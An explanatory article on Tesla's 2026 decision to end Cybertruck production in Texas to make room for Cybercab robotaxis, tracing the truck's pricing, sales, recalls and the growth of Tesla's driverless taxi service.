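# Tesla's decision to wind down the Cybertruck and build more Cybercab robotaxis

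## What Musk announced on 6 November 2026

On 6 November 2026 Elon Musk, chief executive of the American carmaker Tesla, announced that the company would wind down production of the Cybertruck, its stainless-steel electric pickup, around the middle of 2027. Tesla unveiled the truck in 2019, delivered the first ones in November 2023 and builds it at Gigafactory Texas, near Austin. Musk wanted the space there to build more Cybercabs, two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla designed to drive themselves. On 11 November he moved the date to the end of summer 2027.

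The announcement consisted of one sentence on the social network X. Inside the Suits' *The last Cybertruck out of Texas* (2026), a web page that checks executives' statements against their companies' filings, puts it at 06:30 UTC, half past midnight in Texas. Tesla, Musk wrote, would be "winding down production of the Cybertruck at Gigafactory Texas". This would happen "around the middle of next year", and the purpose was "to make room for increased Cybercab production". That was all. Tesla did not immediately respond when Fortune asked for comment, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk once said the Cybertruck would be Tesla's 'best product ever.'*

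Musk named one factory and gave a loose date for the wind-down, but no date for the last truck. He also did not say whether "room" meant floor space, workers or battery cells, all of which a second vehicle in the same factory might need. CNBC reported that Tesla builds the Cybertruck only in Texas, and that Musk did not say whether another plant might take it over (Slashdot's *Tesla to Wind Down Cybertruck Production* (2026) reproduces the passage). A wind-down in Texas would therefore end Cybertruck production unless Tesla set up a line elsewhere, which Musk did not rule out on 6 November.

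News outlets described Musk's announcement with words that mean different things. The investor site Invezz used "cut", which can mean that a line keeps running at a lower rate, for Kumar's (2026) story, *Why is Elon Musk scaling back Cybertruck production at Tesla's Texas factory?* CBS News' *Musk says Tesla will end Cybertruck production in 2027* (2026) had "end" in the headline but "halt", which can be temporary, in the summary. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Tesla to 'wind down' Cybertruck production next year* (2026) kept Musk's verb in English, but the web addresses of its French, Spanish and Italian versions contain verbs that mean "reduce". *Tesla is 'winding down' Cybertruck production at its Texas Gigafactory* (Dent, 2026) was probably the closest to Musk's post, since it kept both the verb and the factory. On the morning of 6 November, "cut" understated the news and "end" slightly overstated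 it. "End" became the better word three days later, when Musk wrote of shutting down the line.

About half an hour after Musk's post that morning, Wes Morrill, the Cybertruck's lead engineer, shared it with what reads like a farewell. Morrill wrote that the truck had been a platform for developing technology and that it "lives on through Cybercab". He thanked the people who had contributed and the owners whose adventures he had enjoyed following. Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla is ending Cybertruck production mid-2027 to make room for Cybercab*, took this as a sign that the decision was final, and TechRadar's *The end of Cybertruck?* said it sounded a bit like an obituary. Both readings seem fair, since an engineer would hardly write this way about a truck that was moving to another plant. But Morrill gave no date or details.

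Musk followed up that day by replying to a user on X who had called the news the "end of an era" and praised the Cybertruck as Tesla's best vehicle so far. He answered "True", but added that the existing fleet would "be around for a long time". "True" could refer to either of the user's remarks.

### The vehicles and who watches the road

Tesla sells the Cybertruck to people who will drive it, while the Cybercab is mainly for selling rides. In early November 2026 the Cybertruck came in three versions: the Dual-Motor AWD (for all-wheel drive), the Premium AWD and the three-motor Cyberbeast. When Musk presented the Cybercab in 2024, he described it as "a little lounge", predicted rides at about 30 to 40 cents a mile and said that people could also buy one. The first Cybercabs went onto Austin's roads in September 2026. That month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the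 federal vehicle safety regulator, began to investigate whether Tesla had properly certified them. Gigafactory Texas also builds the Model Y, Tesla's best-selling car, which has ordinary controls and which Tesla uses for much of its taxi service.

Tesla uses the name Full Self-Driving (FSD) for more than one version of its driving software. The version it sells to car owners steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when necessary, so it is driver assistance despite its name. A variant runs Tesla's robotaxis, whose passengers don't have to watch the road or take over. Some robotaxis carry a safety monitor, a Tesla employee who can intervene if the car makes a mistake. A robotaxi is driverless only when there is no Tesla employee in the car to take over, which Tesla calls "unsupervised".

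The meaning of any count of miles or crashes depends on whether a monitor was on board. If a car with a monitor covers a thousand miles without a crash, the software may have made no serious mistake, or the monitor may have caught its mistakes in time. Only driverless miles test the software without that help. The software's reliability matters more in the Cybercab because a person sitting in one has no wheel or pedals to take over with. If the software disappoints, a Cybercab can't be used as an ordinary car the way a Model Y can.

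Tesla calls its ride service Robotaxi, with a capital letter, but a robotaxi is any taxi that drives itself. On the day of the announcement, Tesla had a presence in seven cities, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's list. Cybercabs were on the road in Austin, and the service used Model Ys in Houston, Dallas and Fort Worth, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. The list doesn't include the level of supervision in each city, so it's unclear from the list how many of the seven had driverless rides. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already operating in 15 American cities.

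### Orders, prices and a new date

About 80 minutes before Musk's post, Juurikas reports, Tesla raised its American Cybertruck prices and stopped taking new orders for the cheapest version. It was the second price increase in under three months. By 11 November only the Cyberbeast was still on sale, and its price had risen again, Levin reports in *Tesla Extends Cybertruck Production Run To Work Through Order Backlog*.

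| Version | Before the increase | 6 November | By 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-Motor AWD | $74,990 | $82,490, new orders paused | not on sale |
| Premium AWD | $84,990 | $92,490 | not on sale |
| Cyberbeast | $99,990 | $102,490 | $110,000 |

The cheapest Cybertruck available to order therefore went from $74,990 to $110,000 in less than a week, a rise of 47 per cent. Most carmakers discount a model they are discontinuing. Juurikas attributes the increase to Tesla having little reason to pursue sales volume, since it has promised the production line to the Cybercab. Tesla also raised prices when it discontinued the Model S and Model X, its older luxury cars. Musk announced their end in January 2026, custom orders closed on 31 March, and within days Tesla added $15,000 to the price of every car left in stock.

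Details of what would happen to existing orders emerged over several days and kept changing. On 8 November *Tesla to add Cybertruck shift to clear orders before dismantling line* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Tesla would put on an extra shift. *Tesla to add production shift to meet Cybertruck backlog before its phase-out* (Hess, 2026) attributes the plan to Musk. On 9 November Musk said Tesla would have to return deposits to "a lot of people", although the extra shift had seemed to mean that everyone in the queue would get a truck. He said Tesla would build as many as it could before "shutting down the line in about 8 months", which points to early July 2027. *Musk says many Cybertruck buyers will get deposits back as production ends* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that Tesla's website still seemed to be accepting new orders that day. Musk gave no timetable for the refunds and no rule for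 deciding which orders Tesla would fill, according to *Tesla Says Cybertruck Orders Outpace Output Before Texas Line Winds Down* (EconoTimes, 2026).

On 11 November Musk wrote that production would instead continue through the end of summer 2027 so that Tesla could work through more of the backlog. CBS News' *Tesla extending Cybertruck production through summer 2027 to clear backlog* describes the extension as a few additional months, though early July to late September is about two and a half. In a reply Musk conceded that the extension was "not the smartest move from a profit-maximizing standpoint" and attributed it to "sentimentality". Levin suspects that it was partly meant to placate loyal customers, more than 5,000 of whom had signed a petition to keep the truck in production.

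Musk said on 9 November that orders far exceeded the production rate, but Kalmowitz (2026) replied in *Elon Musk Insists Tesla Cybertruck Demand Is So Strong* that the sales figures suggest otherwise. The two claims could both be true, because Tesla was building so few trucks, though Musk had once predicted sales of at least 250,000 a year. Tesla doesn't publish Cybertruck output separately, but includes it in "Other Models", along with the Semi lorry and the last of the Model S and Model X. Juurikas gives production in that category as 7,004 for the third quarter of 2026, so Tesla can't have built more Cybertrucks than that in the quarter. At that rate, eight months of production would come to at most about 18,700 trucks (7,004 ÷ 3 × 8), so a queue of 20,000 would have been enough to leave some buyers without one, before counting any output from the extra shift.

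The timing of the orders weakens the claim further. After the announcement, some fans said on social media that they were placing new orders, or upgrading old ones, while they still could. Part of the queue Musk described on 9 November may therefore have resulted from his 6 November post. Such last-chance orders are little evidence of demand before the announcement.

Musk's remark that the fleet would be around for a long time implies that Tesla will keep supporting it, but he made no commitment about spare parts, repairs or warranties in his announcements of 6, 9 and 11 November. That matters to people like Victor Botnari, who owns a Cybertruck and runs a Las Vegas repair business that services Teslas. Botnari told Newsweek that he had expected the truck to stay in production for at least ten years (Backus, *Tesla Cybertruck Discontinued*).

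The announcements also did not cover what the people who build the truck will do once the line closes. In the short run, the extra shift means more work on the truck, whereas in April 2025 Tesla was reportedly moving workers off the Cybertruck lines and lowering its production targets (Rogelberg, 2025, *Tesla is reportedly pulling workers off Cybertruck factory lines*). Some workers could presumably move to the Cybercab line in the same factory, though Musk did not say so.

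There was also still a slim chance that another factory would build the Cybertruck. Unplugged Performance, which makes Tesla accessories, said it was looking for investors to take over production. The idea came from Unplugged, not Tesla, and the Reuters headline about dismantling the line suggests that any successor would have to start almost from scratch.

The only source for the closure date so far is Musk, who changed it within a week. Tesla's filings with the securities regulator would be firmer evidence of the plan than posts on X. The annual report of January 2026 lists the Cybertruck among five consumer vehicles, and the quarterly report of 22 October, two weeks before the announcement, doesn't mention it. Inside the Suits points out that the October report was plain about the Model S and Model X, attributing lower deliveries to "the product sunset in mid-2026". The next annual report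 is due around the end of January 2027, and the quarterly reports that would cover the closure are due in July and October.

Musk wrote on 9 November that Tesla was closing the Cybertruck line because of the "opportunity cost", not because the truck was unprofitable. He said the effort going into a complicated truck would be worth far more if it went into extra Cybercabs. The obvious rival explanation is that too few people were buying the truck. Kelley Blue Book, a car-valuation company, estimates that American sales fell by 48 per cent in 2025 and by another 28 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the worse a truck sells, the less Tesla loses by giving up its place in the factory. To separate them, we would need to know whether Tesla would have closed a line that was turning out 250,000 trucks a year to build more taxis, and whether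 it would have kept this one open if there had been no Cybercab to replace it.

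## The Cybertruck from launch to falling sales, 2019 to 2026

On 21 November 2019 Musk unveiled the Cybertruck at Tesla's design studio in Hawthorne, California. He promised that production would start in late 2021, with prices from $39,900, or $69,900 for a three-motor version, according to 华尔街见闻's *特斯拉Cybertruck* (2026), a history of the truck from a Chinese financial news site. Stumpf writes in *Tesla Is Squeezing More Money Out Of The Cybertruck Before It Dies* that Tesla also promised up to 500 miles of range and 14,000 pounds of towing capacity. The body was supposed to withstand sledgehammers and firearms.

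Musk had called the truck Tesla's "best product ever" a month earlier, on a call with investors. Headline writers used the phrase against him in 2026, but Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as adding at the time that this was only his opinion and that he "could be totally out to lunch here".

The unveiling is best known for a demonstration that failed. Tesla's chief designer, Franz von Holzhausen, threw a metal ball at two of the truck's supposedly shatter-resistant windows, and both cracked. Musk later said an earlier sledgehammer blow to the door had damaged the base of the glass. Four years later, von Holzhausen tried again with a baseball, a much gentler test, and the glass held.

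Anyone could reserve a Cybertruck with a refundable $100 deposit. Musk said that Tesla had 146,000 reservations after two days and 250,000 after five. Those 250,000 deposits came to $25 million, while the trucks would have cost about $10 billion even at the lowest price. Some people hoped to sell their places in the queue, and listed them on eBay for $1,000 to $8,000. Kelley Blue Book's estimates of American sales from 2024 to September 2026 add up to 70,788, or 28 per cent of the reservations from the first five days, and some buyers had presumably never reserved.

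### What Tesla delivered, and at what price

Production started almost two years late. In August 2021 Tesla postponed it to 2022, announcing the change only in a note on the reservation page, and later postponed it again to 2023. Musk blamed supply chain shortages. Tesla built the first truck in Texas in July 2023, in what it described as trial production, and made the first customer deliveries on 30 November.

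By then the advertised starting price was $60,990, 53 per cent more than in 2019. American consumer prices had risen by about a fifth, which would account for around $8,000 of the $21,090 difference. Early customers couldn't buy a truck for $60,990. Backus notes that some of the first versions cost more than twice the original $39,900, and Kelley Blue Book reported that in August 2024 Tesla stopped selling Cybertrucks for less than $100,000. The table shows the cheapest version on offer in the United States at each stage, before delivery fees.

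| Date | Cheapest Cybertruck |
|---|---|
| November 2019 (promised) | $39,900 |
| November 2023 (advertised) | $60,990 |
| August 2024 | over $100,000 |
| April 2025 | $69,990 |
| Start of 2026 | about $80,000 |
| 19 February 2026 | $59,990 |
| 1 March 2026 | $69,990 |
| August 2026 | $74,990 |
| 26 November 2026 | $114,990 |

Tesla tried a cheaper truck twice. The first, launched in April 2025, had rear-wheel drive and cost about $10,000 less than the all-wheel-drive version, but it lacked air suspension, a bed cover and power sockets in the bed. *Musk finally launches a new low-cost $70,000 Cybertruck* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that Tesla's fans and investors expected little demand for it. Tesla dropped it after five months. It sold only 173, according to Tarantas News' *Tesla Discontinues Cybertruck RWD Long Range; Only 173 Sold*, which based the count on a service campaign for a type of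 steel wheel that only this version had.

Tesla's second attempt, the dual-motor truck of February 2026, went better. It kept the sockets and the bed cover, and its $59,990 price was the lowest ever for a Cybertruck, though still 50 per cent above the price promised in 2019. Musk said the price would last ten days. On 1 March Tesla raised it by $10,000 and delayed delivery of new orders to 2027, according to 网通社's *特斯拉上调美国市场Cybertruck售价并暂停入门版订单* (2026). Such a long wait suggests either that many people wanted the truck at $59,990 or that Tesla was building very few of them. *Tesla raises Cybertruck prices on 2 US models* (Betz, 2026) reports another $5,000 increase in August.

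Tesla never delivered the 500-mile range. The February 2026 truck could go 325 miles, and the Cyberbeast is officially rated at 320. Tesla had planned to sell an extra battery for the cargo bed, but it removed the option from its website in April 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book. The towing capacity also fell short of what Tesla had promised. Tesla came closest to Musk's boasts on acceleration. ABC News' *Tesla's Cybertruck heads for an exit after years of hype and division* (2026) repeats his claim to Automotive News that the Cybertruck was "a better sports car than a Porsche 911". Tesla claims that the Cyberbeast reaches 60 miles an hour in 2.6 seconds.

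The last price in the table is for the Cyberbeast after another $5,000 increase. 金融界's *特斯拉再上调美国市场Cybertruck售价，唯一可下单的Cyberbeast版涨5000美元* (2026) reports that on the day of the increase, people in China who had reserved a Cybertruck began to receive emails about the return of their 1,000-yuan deposits. Tesla offered them charging worth up to 1,499 yuan if they bought a Model 3 or Model Y instead.

### An unusual truck to build

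Most carmakers press body panels from fairly soft steel or aluminium and then paint them. The Cybertruck's panels are stainless steel, made much harder by cold rolling. This steel is difficult to press into curves and springs back when bent, so the truck has flat faces and straight folds. Tesla saves the cost of painting the panels, but no paint hides scratches or badly fitting edges. Musk claimed that the alloy was the same as in the Starship rocket built by SpaceX, his space company. Reuters found that the two were closely related variants, 华尔街见闻 reports.

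The Cybertruck also runs its lights, windows and other small equipment at 48 volts, rather than the 12 volts long used in cars. Electrical power is voltage times current, so a 480-watt motor that draws 40 amps at 12 volts needs only 10 amps at 48. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so a quarter of the current wastes a sixteenth as much power in the same wire. Tesla can therefore use thinner, lighter and cheaper cable. But suppliers had spent decades making 12-volt components, so Tesla had to design 48-volt ones or persuade suppliers to make them.

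In an ordinary car, a metal shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. The Cybertruck instead steers by wire, using sensors to measure how far the driver has turned the steering wheel and electric motors to turn the road wheels to match. Software can make the steering quicker in a car park and less sensitive on a motorway. But without a shaft as a backup, the system needs duplicate sensors, motors and power supplies, which add cost.

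Tesla also makes large sections of the truck's underbody as single aluminium castings, by forcing molten metal into a mould under high pressure. Each casting replaces many smaller parts that robots would otherwise weld together. The casting machines are enormous, though, and a flaw anywhere in a casting can mean scrapping all of it.

Morrill, the lead engineer, didn't say which of these parts or methods carried over to the Cybercab. Steering by wire seems most likely, since a car with no steering wheel has to steer electronically. The 48-volt wiring and the castings would also suit a taxi that Tesla wants to build cheaply and in large numbers.

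### How many Tesla sold

With no sales figures from Tesla, the most widely quoted are Kelley Blue Book's estimates, which cover only the United States.

| Period | Estimated US sales | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38,965 | first full year |
| 2025 | 20,237 | −48% |
| January to September 2026 | 11,586 | −28% |

At the 2026 pace, Tesla would sell about 15,400 trucks in a year (11,586 ÷ 9 × 12). In May 2023 Musk predicted that it could eventually sell between 250,000 and 500,000 a year. The 2026 pace is 6 per cent of the lower figure and 3 per cent of the higher one. Later, around the time of the first deliveries, he said that Tesla would probably reach "roughly a quarter million Cybertrucks a year" sometime in 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybertruck is in crisis* (2025).

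Kelley Blue Book's estimate for 2024 looks about right. IBTimes UK's *Production Pause or PR Pivot?* (2025) reports that Tesla disclosed fewer than 50,000 Cybertruck deliveries in a recall notice of 20 March 2025. Adding eleven weeks of sales at the average 2025 pace to the 2024 estimate gives about 43,000, which is consistent with Tesla's disclosure.

The later estimates may be too low. If sales in the first nine months of 2026 were 28 per cent lower than a year earlier, Kelley Blue Book must have counted about 16,100 sales in the first nine months of 2025, which leaves only about 4,100 for the last quarter. But the data firm S&P Global Mobility counted 7,071 new Cybertruck registrations in that quarter. Some buyers may have bought in September and registered in October, which would explain part of the difference. If all 7,071 were sold in the last quarter, sales for 2025 were about 23,200,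 and the fall was about 40 per cent instead of 48.

There is a similar gap in 2026. Kelley Blue Book's figures imply about 4,300 American sales between July and September. *Tesla's Cybertruck sales still unimpressive despite cheaper model* (Lambert, 2026) estimates 7,000 to 8,000 for the same quarter by taking the 8,295 vehicles that Tesla delivered worldwide in its "Other Models" category and subtracting the Semi and the last few hundred Model S and Model X cars. Exports could explain some of the difference. Even Lambert's estimate amounts to about 30,000 trucks a year, an eighth of Musk's lower forecast.

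### Unsold trucks, pauses and a helpful customer

Signs of weak demand appeared early in 2025. Tesla began the second quarter with about 2,400 unsold Cybertrucks, worth more than $200 million, according to Electrek. Some belonged to the Foundation Series, an early edition that Tesla had stopped building in October 2024. Tesla offered discounts that averaged about $8,000 and went up to $10,000, but the stock shrank by only about 100 trucks in most of a month. Workers told Business Insider that the Cybertruck teams were operating at a fraction of their original capacity.

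Torque News cites reports that Tesla had more than 10,000 unsold Cybertrucks, worth almost $800 million, in early May 2025. This is hard to believe, because for the stock to grow from 2,400 to 10,000 in about a month, Tesla would have had to build some 7,600 more trucks than it sold while it was cutting production.

The factory's pauses are weaker evidence of low demand for the Cybertruck than the discounts. Tesla stopped the Cybertruck line for three days in December 2024 and told workers it was short of batteries, which is a supply problem. The pauses in late May and at the start of July 2025 also affected the Model Y, so they are little evidence of low demand for the truck in particular. Tesla said the July pause was for maintenance that would let it increase output, but didn't say of which vehicle.

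American buyers lost the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric vehicles at the end of September 2025, after President Trump ended it. That probably contributed to the 28 per cent fall in 2026, because buyers could still claim the credit for the first nine months of 2025. It can't explain much of the larger earlier fall, most of which happened while the credit was still available.

SpaceX bought 1,279 of the 7,071 Cybertrucks registered in the last three months of 2025, the first quarter without the credit, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybertruck sales inflated* (2026). Musk's other companies bought another 60, bringing their combined share to 19 per cent. Electrek calculates that without these purchases, registrations would have fallen by 51 per cent from a year earlier. That figure implies a fall of about 40 per cent with them included.

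SpaceX spent $131 million on Cybertrucks in 2025 at suggested retail prices, according to its own filing, as Sriram (2026) reported. Kelley Blue Book's *2025 Tesla Cybertruck* lists the all-wheel-drive version at $82,235 and the Cyberbeast at $102,235, so the money would have bought about 1,280 to 1,590 trucks. Tesla recorded $143.3 million of revenue from SpaceX that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

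Stumpf (2026), in *SpaceX Bought Nearly 20% Of Tesla Cybertrucks Sold In Q4*, reports Morrill's statement that SpaceX was replacing its old petrol-powered support vehicles with Cybertrucks. It is less clear why xAI, Musk's artificial intelligence company, bought about 50. Whatever the reasons, purchases by companies that Musk runs are poor evidence that the public wanted the truck. These purchases soon fell as well, to 158 in January 2026 and 67 in February.

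### Recalls and owners

Tesla had recalled the Cybertruck 11 times by November 2026. Several of the recalls were for parts that could come loose. In April 2024 Tesla recalled 3,878 trucks because the pad on the accelerator pedal could slip off and jam against the interior trim. In March 2025 it recalled 46,096, nearly all it had delivered, because a steel trim panel along the edge of the roof could come unglued. Trim beside the cargo bed and an optional off-road light bar could also come loose.

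Other recalls were for electrical parts, including a windscreen wiper motor that could fail and an inverter, which feeds the drive motors, that could cut power to the wheels. Software or settings caused several more, including recalls for a reversing camera that was slow to show a picture and front parking lights that were too bright. The largest recall, in early 2024, covered about 2.19 million Teslas of several models because the lettering on some warning lights was too small.

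The total of eleven recalls is a poor measure of the truck's quality, since a recall over font size counts the same as one over a jammed accelerator. A body panel that could fall off almost every truck on the road is much better evidence of a problem. The Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 was blown up deliberately and had no fault, according to investigators, who found petrol canisters and firework mortars in the bed.

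Many owners love the truck. Owners' ratings on Kelley Blue Book average 4.5 out of 5, though people who pay this much for such a conspicuous vehicle are likely to be enthusiasts. Botnari, the Las Vegas repairer, called it "the best car I've ever driven" and especially praised its self-driving. But he worried about the supply of parts, because some parts for the discontinued Model S and Model X are already on back order. Morrill told another user on X that Tesla would keep supplying parts and service for the Cybertruck, a clearer promise than any Musk made in his announcements.

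Ross Blankenship, an owner in Colorado, told the Associated Press that the truck had reminded him of the video game Halo, which he played as a child. He said he agreed with Musk's politics but found it "a little heartbreaking" that people treated his truck as a political symbol.

### Why so few people bought it

Price probably explains the reservations that never became sales. Spencer Penn, a former Tesla executive, at first thought the truck's appearance was "madness", but came round to it and reserved one. He didn't end up with a Cybertruck after the first ones went on sale for at least double the promised price. But price doesn't explain why sales fell after 2024. Tesla sold the most trucks in the year it charged the most, and sales roughly halved as the price of the cheapest version fell. Most likely, the first buyers were fans who had waited since 2019 and would pay almost anything,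 and once they had their trucks, Tesla had to find buyers who cared more about price.

The design also doesn't by itself explain why sales fell, since the truck looked the same in 2025 as it had in 2024, but it may well have limited how many people would ever consider buying one. In *The Cybertruck is a Flop*, Appel argues that Tesla put off electric-car buyers with a "brash and inefficient" pickup just as they had dozens of alternatives. Appel notes that Ford and General Motors both increased their electric sales strongly in 2024, largely thanks to the Mustang Mach-E and the Chevrolet Equinox EV. However, those are fairly conventional family cars, and their success doesn't show that a conventional electric pickup would have sold well.

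Musk's politics fit the timing better. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and protesters gathered outside Tesla showrooms across the country. Vandals burned charging stations and painted graffiti on dealerships. Strangers shouted "Nazi!" at Cybertruck drivers, and Botnari said that driving his had been "kind of scary". But the protests were against Musk and Tesla as a whole, and Tesla's total deliveries fell by only 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Politics could be the main cause only if it hurt the Cybertruck far more than Tesla's other models. That is possible, since the Cybertruck is the easiest Tesla to recognise. But Tesla would also have been running out of fans from the original queue in 2025, so the sales figures alone can't separate the two effects.

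Electric pickups sold badly because they were expensive and buyers worried about range. The best comparison is Ford's F-150 Lightning, an electric version of a popular, ordinary-looking truck. Ford sold 27,307 of them in 2025, according to Fast Company Middle East, about 7,000 more than Kelley Blue Book's estimate for the Cybertruck. The Cybertruck had outsold every other electric pickup in 2024, so Ford sold at most about 39,000 Lightnings that year. Lightning sales fell by at most 30 per cent in 2025, while Cybertruck sales fell by 40 to 48 per cent. The weak market could account for much of the Cybertruck's decline, but at least a quarter of it had to do with the truck or Tesla.

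The Lightning's sales also show how unrealistic Musk's forecast was. It had none of the Cybertruck's political controversy or strange design, and it was the best-selling electric pickup in America in 2025. But it sold only 11 per cent of the 250,000 a year that Musk had predicted for the Cybertruck, and Ford stopped making it that December.

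## Tesla's robotaxi service before the Cybercab, 2025 to August 2026

Musk's forecasts for robotaxis have missed by even more than his forecast for Cybertruck sales. Quartz's *Tesla is racing to a robotaxi future. Waymo is already there* traces his promises of a self-driving fleet back to at least 2013. In 2019 he predicted "a million robotaxis on the road" by 2020. In May 2025 he told CNBC that Tesla would start with about ten and probably have 1,000 "within a few months". Tesla put its first robotaxis into service that June, with about a dozen in Austin. In July he said the service would probably reach about half the American population by the end of the year, and in October he predicted 500 or more cars in the Austin area by then. Electrek reported that an early independent count found 32. The first official count, in May 2026, was 42 for all of Texas.

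### How the cars drive themselves

Until September 2026, Tesla's driverless taxis were Model Ys, which rely on cameras to see. The cameras photograph the road on all sides many times a second, and a computer in the car feeds the pictures into a neural network, a mathematical formula with a huge number of adjustable values. The network calculates a steering angle and whether to speed up, slow down or keep the same speed. The car carries out these instructions, then repeats the process with the next pictures.

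In essence, Tesla trains the network on video from cars that people drove, instead of having programmers write a rule for every situation. A training program compares the network's steering and speed with what the human driver did, adjusts the network's values slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A network trained this way can cope with scenes no programmer thought of. But it may do badly in situations that rarely appear in the video, and when it makes a mistake, engineers can't just look up a faulty rule and correct it.

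The car needs a satnav-style map to plan its route, but not a detailed map of the local roads. Fortune (2025) pointed out before the launch that Tesla might therefore be able to spend less time in a city before opening the service there. Tesla still limits the service in each city to a fixed area, called a geofence.

If a car gets stuck, Tesla employees in Austin or the San Francisco Bay Area can help remotely. They can advise the software, approve a manoeuvre, or drive the car themselves, but only below 10 miles an hour, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote staff at other robotaxi companies typically only advise. Driving a stuck car remotely should clear the road sooner, but the remote driver relies on slightly delayed video, and by July 2026 Tesla's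 remote drivers had crashed at least three cars.

### The argument over lidar and maps

Waymo's cars use cameras and lidar, which measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their reflections. If a reflection returns after 100 billionths of a second, the light has travelled about 30 metres and the object is about 15 metres away. Camera images don't measure distance directly, so Tesla's network has to estimate it from clues such as size, perspective and motion. Waymo also maps each city in high definition before it starts service there, so that its cars can compare what they detect with a record of the lanes, kerbs and signs.

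Tesla's case is mainly about cost, since cameras are cheap and it builds its own cars. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) cites analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC who think this combination could open a new commercial route for the industry. Musk says Tesla's technology "works anywhere" and has criticised Waymo for mapping and testing so much before it enters a city.

Wang Haojun, finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, replies that cutting vehicle costs alone brings little advantage, because an operator also pays for charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, data, and staff on the ground and at remote desks. Pony.ai competes with Tesla's approach, so Wang has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. A cheap car that needs a paid monitor, or a lot of help from remote staff, may cost more to run than an expensive one that needs neither. Tesla's slow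 expansion also suggests that maps weren't the main obstacle. If they had been, Tesla should have grown faster than Waymo, but it grew far more slowly.

The safety case for lidar is that it measures distance directly, works in the dark and provides a separate measurement when the cameras are wrong. Musk has argued that adding a second type of sensor can be a hazard, because the software must choose between conflicting readings. Maps can also be out of date, for example after roadworks begin, so every car must be able to drive without an accurate one. Zhou Guang, head of the Chinese self-driving company DeepRoute, told 刘 that the industry can't depend on prior information and fixed rules forever.

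In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a robotaxi as it crept towards a row of plastic posts around a widened pavement, reversed, crept forward again and drove through them. Reddit users found the corner on Google Street View, where the posts appear in pictures from February 2024, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. A detailed map could have included the posts and helped the car avoid them. Lidar might not have helped much, because the car's hesitation suggests that it had already detected something. A remote worker may also have approved the manoeuvre, which would make this partly a human error.

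*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. Waymo's record, including this result, shows that a taxi with lidar and maps can be safe, but not that a taxi needs them to be safe.

### Austin, from monitors to empty front seats

The service opened on 22 June 2025 in part of southern Austin, for riders Tesla had picked, many of them enthusiasts with large online followings. They paid $4.20 a ride, a joke about marijuana, and a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat. Tesla published no first-day figures, but Fortune (2025) spotted some on a control-room screen in a photograph posted by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence. They showed 112 rides and 499 miles, or about 4.5 miles a ride. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that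 he hadn't expected so many videos of bad driving on the first day.

Tesla expanded to the San Francisco Bay Area in July 2025, using the same app, but those cars had human drivers, so they weren't really robotaxis. That November, a Tesla lawyer told California's regulators in an email that the software there was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". By late May 2026, Tesla had roughly 580 cars in San Francisco, many times the size of its Texas fleet.

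In December 2025 Tesla began testing cars in Austin with nobody inside. The first public rides without a monitor followed on 22 January 2026. Elluswamy wrote that Tesla was starting with "a few unsupervised vehicles" among the others, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026). Dnistran's *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It's Nowhere Near That* (2026) reported that Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that follows the fleet, found one unsupervised car on the first day and eight a month later. David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, said it took him 58 robotaxis to get one without a monitor.

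BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that a second Tesla accompanied some of these early rides. An employee in a following car can't grab the wheel, but can watch for trouble and reach the robotaxi quickly. Within days, Musk told investors that Tesla had stopped using the following car too, according to a transcript from Stock Alarm.

Tesla expanded the driverless area in Austin in the spring and began service in Dallas and Houston in April. On 3 June it announced that driverless rides were available throughout the Austin metropolitan area, as IT之家's *特斯拉在奥斯汀推出无安全员自动驾驶出租车服务* (2026) reported. The News International's *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin* (2026) described this as the start of driverless service, but that had begun more than four months earlier. In July Tesla stopped using safety monitors in Miami and began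 service in Tampa and Orlando.

The June announcement described the area where a driverless car might pick someone up. Tesla didn't say that every car there would be driverless, and didn't answer when Bloomberg asked. A Bloomberg reporter who tried the Austin service around that time had a human monitor on three out of ten rides, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

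In August, Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that the cars there might be running without monitors. Musk had said the monitors would be gone from the whole fleet by the end of 2025. The news came from the website Robotaxi Tracker, not from Tesla. Ethan McKanna, the engineering student who runs the site, told The Verge that all 170 Austin rides it had logged over two weeks were driverless, in 54 different cars.

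If monitors had still been on 2 per cent of rides, a random sample of 170 rides would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of including none with a monitor (0.98 to the power of 170). The sample wasn't random, because users of the tracker had logged most of the rides, but riders on Reddit and X also reported that the monitors were gone. McKanna was an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team that summer, which is a reason for some caution about his figures.

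The number of cars is less certain than the absence of monitors. A week earlier, the tracker had shown 28 driverless cars in six Texas and Florida markets. McKanna said some of his data had been out of date, so part of the apparent increase came from better counting. He also estimated that Dallas and Houston had roughly 30 driverless Teslas, for a Texas total of about 84.

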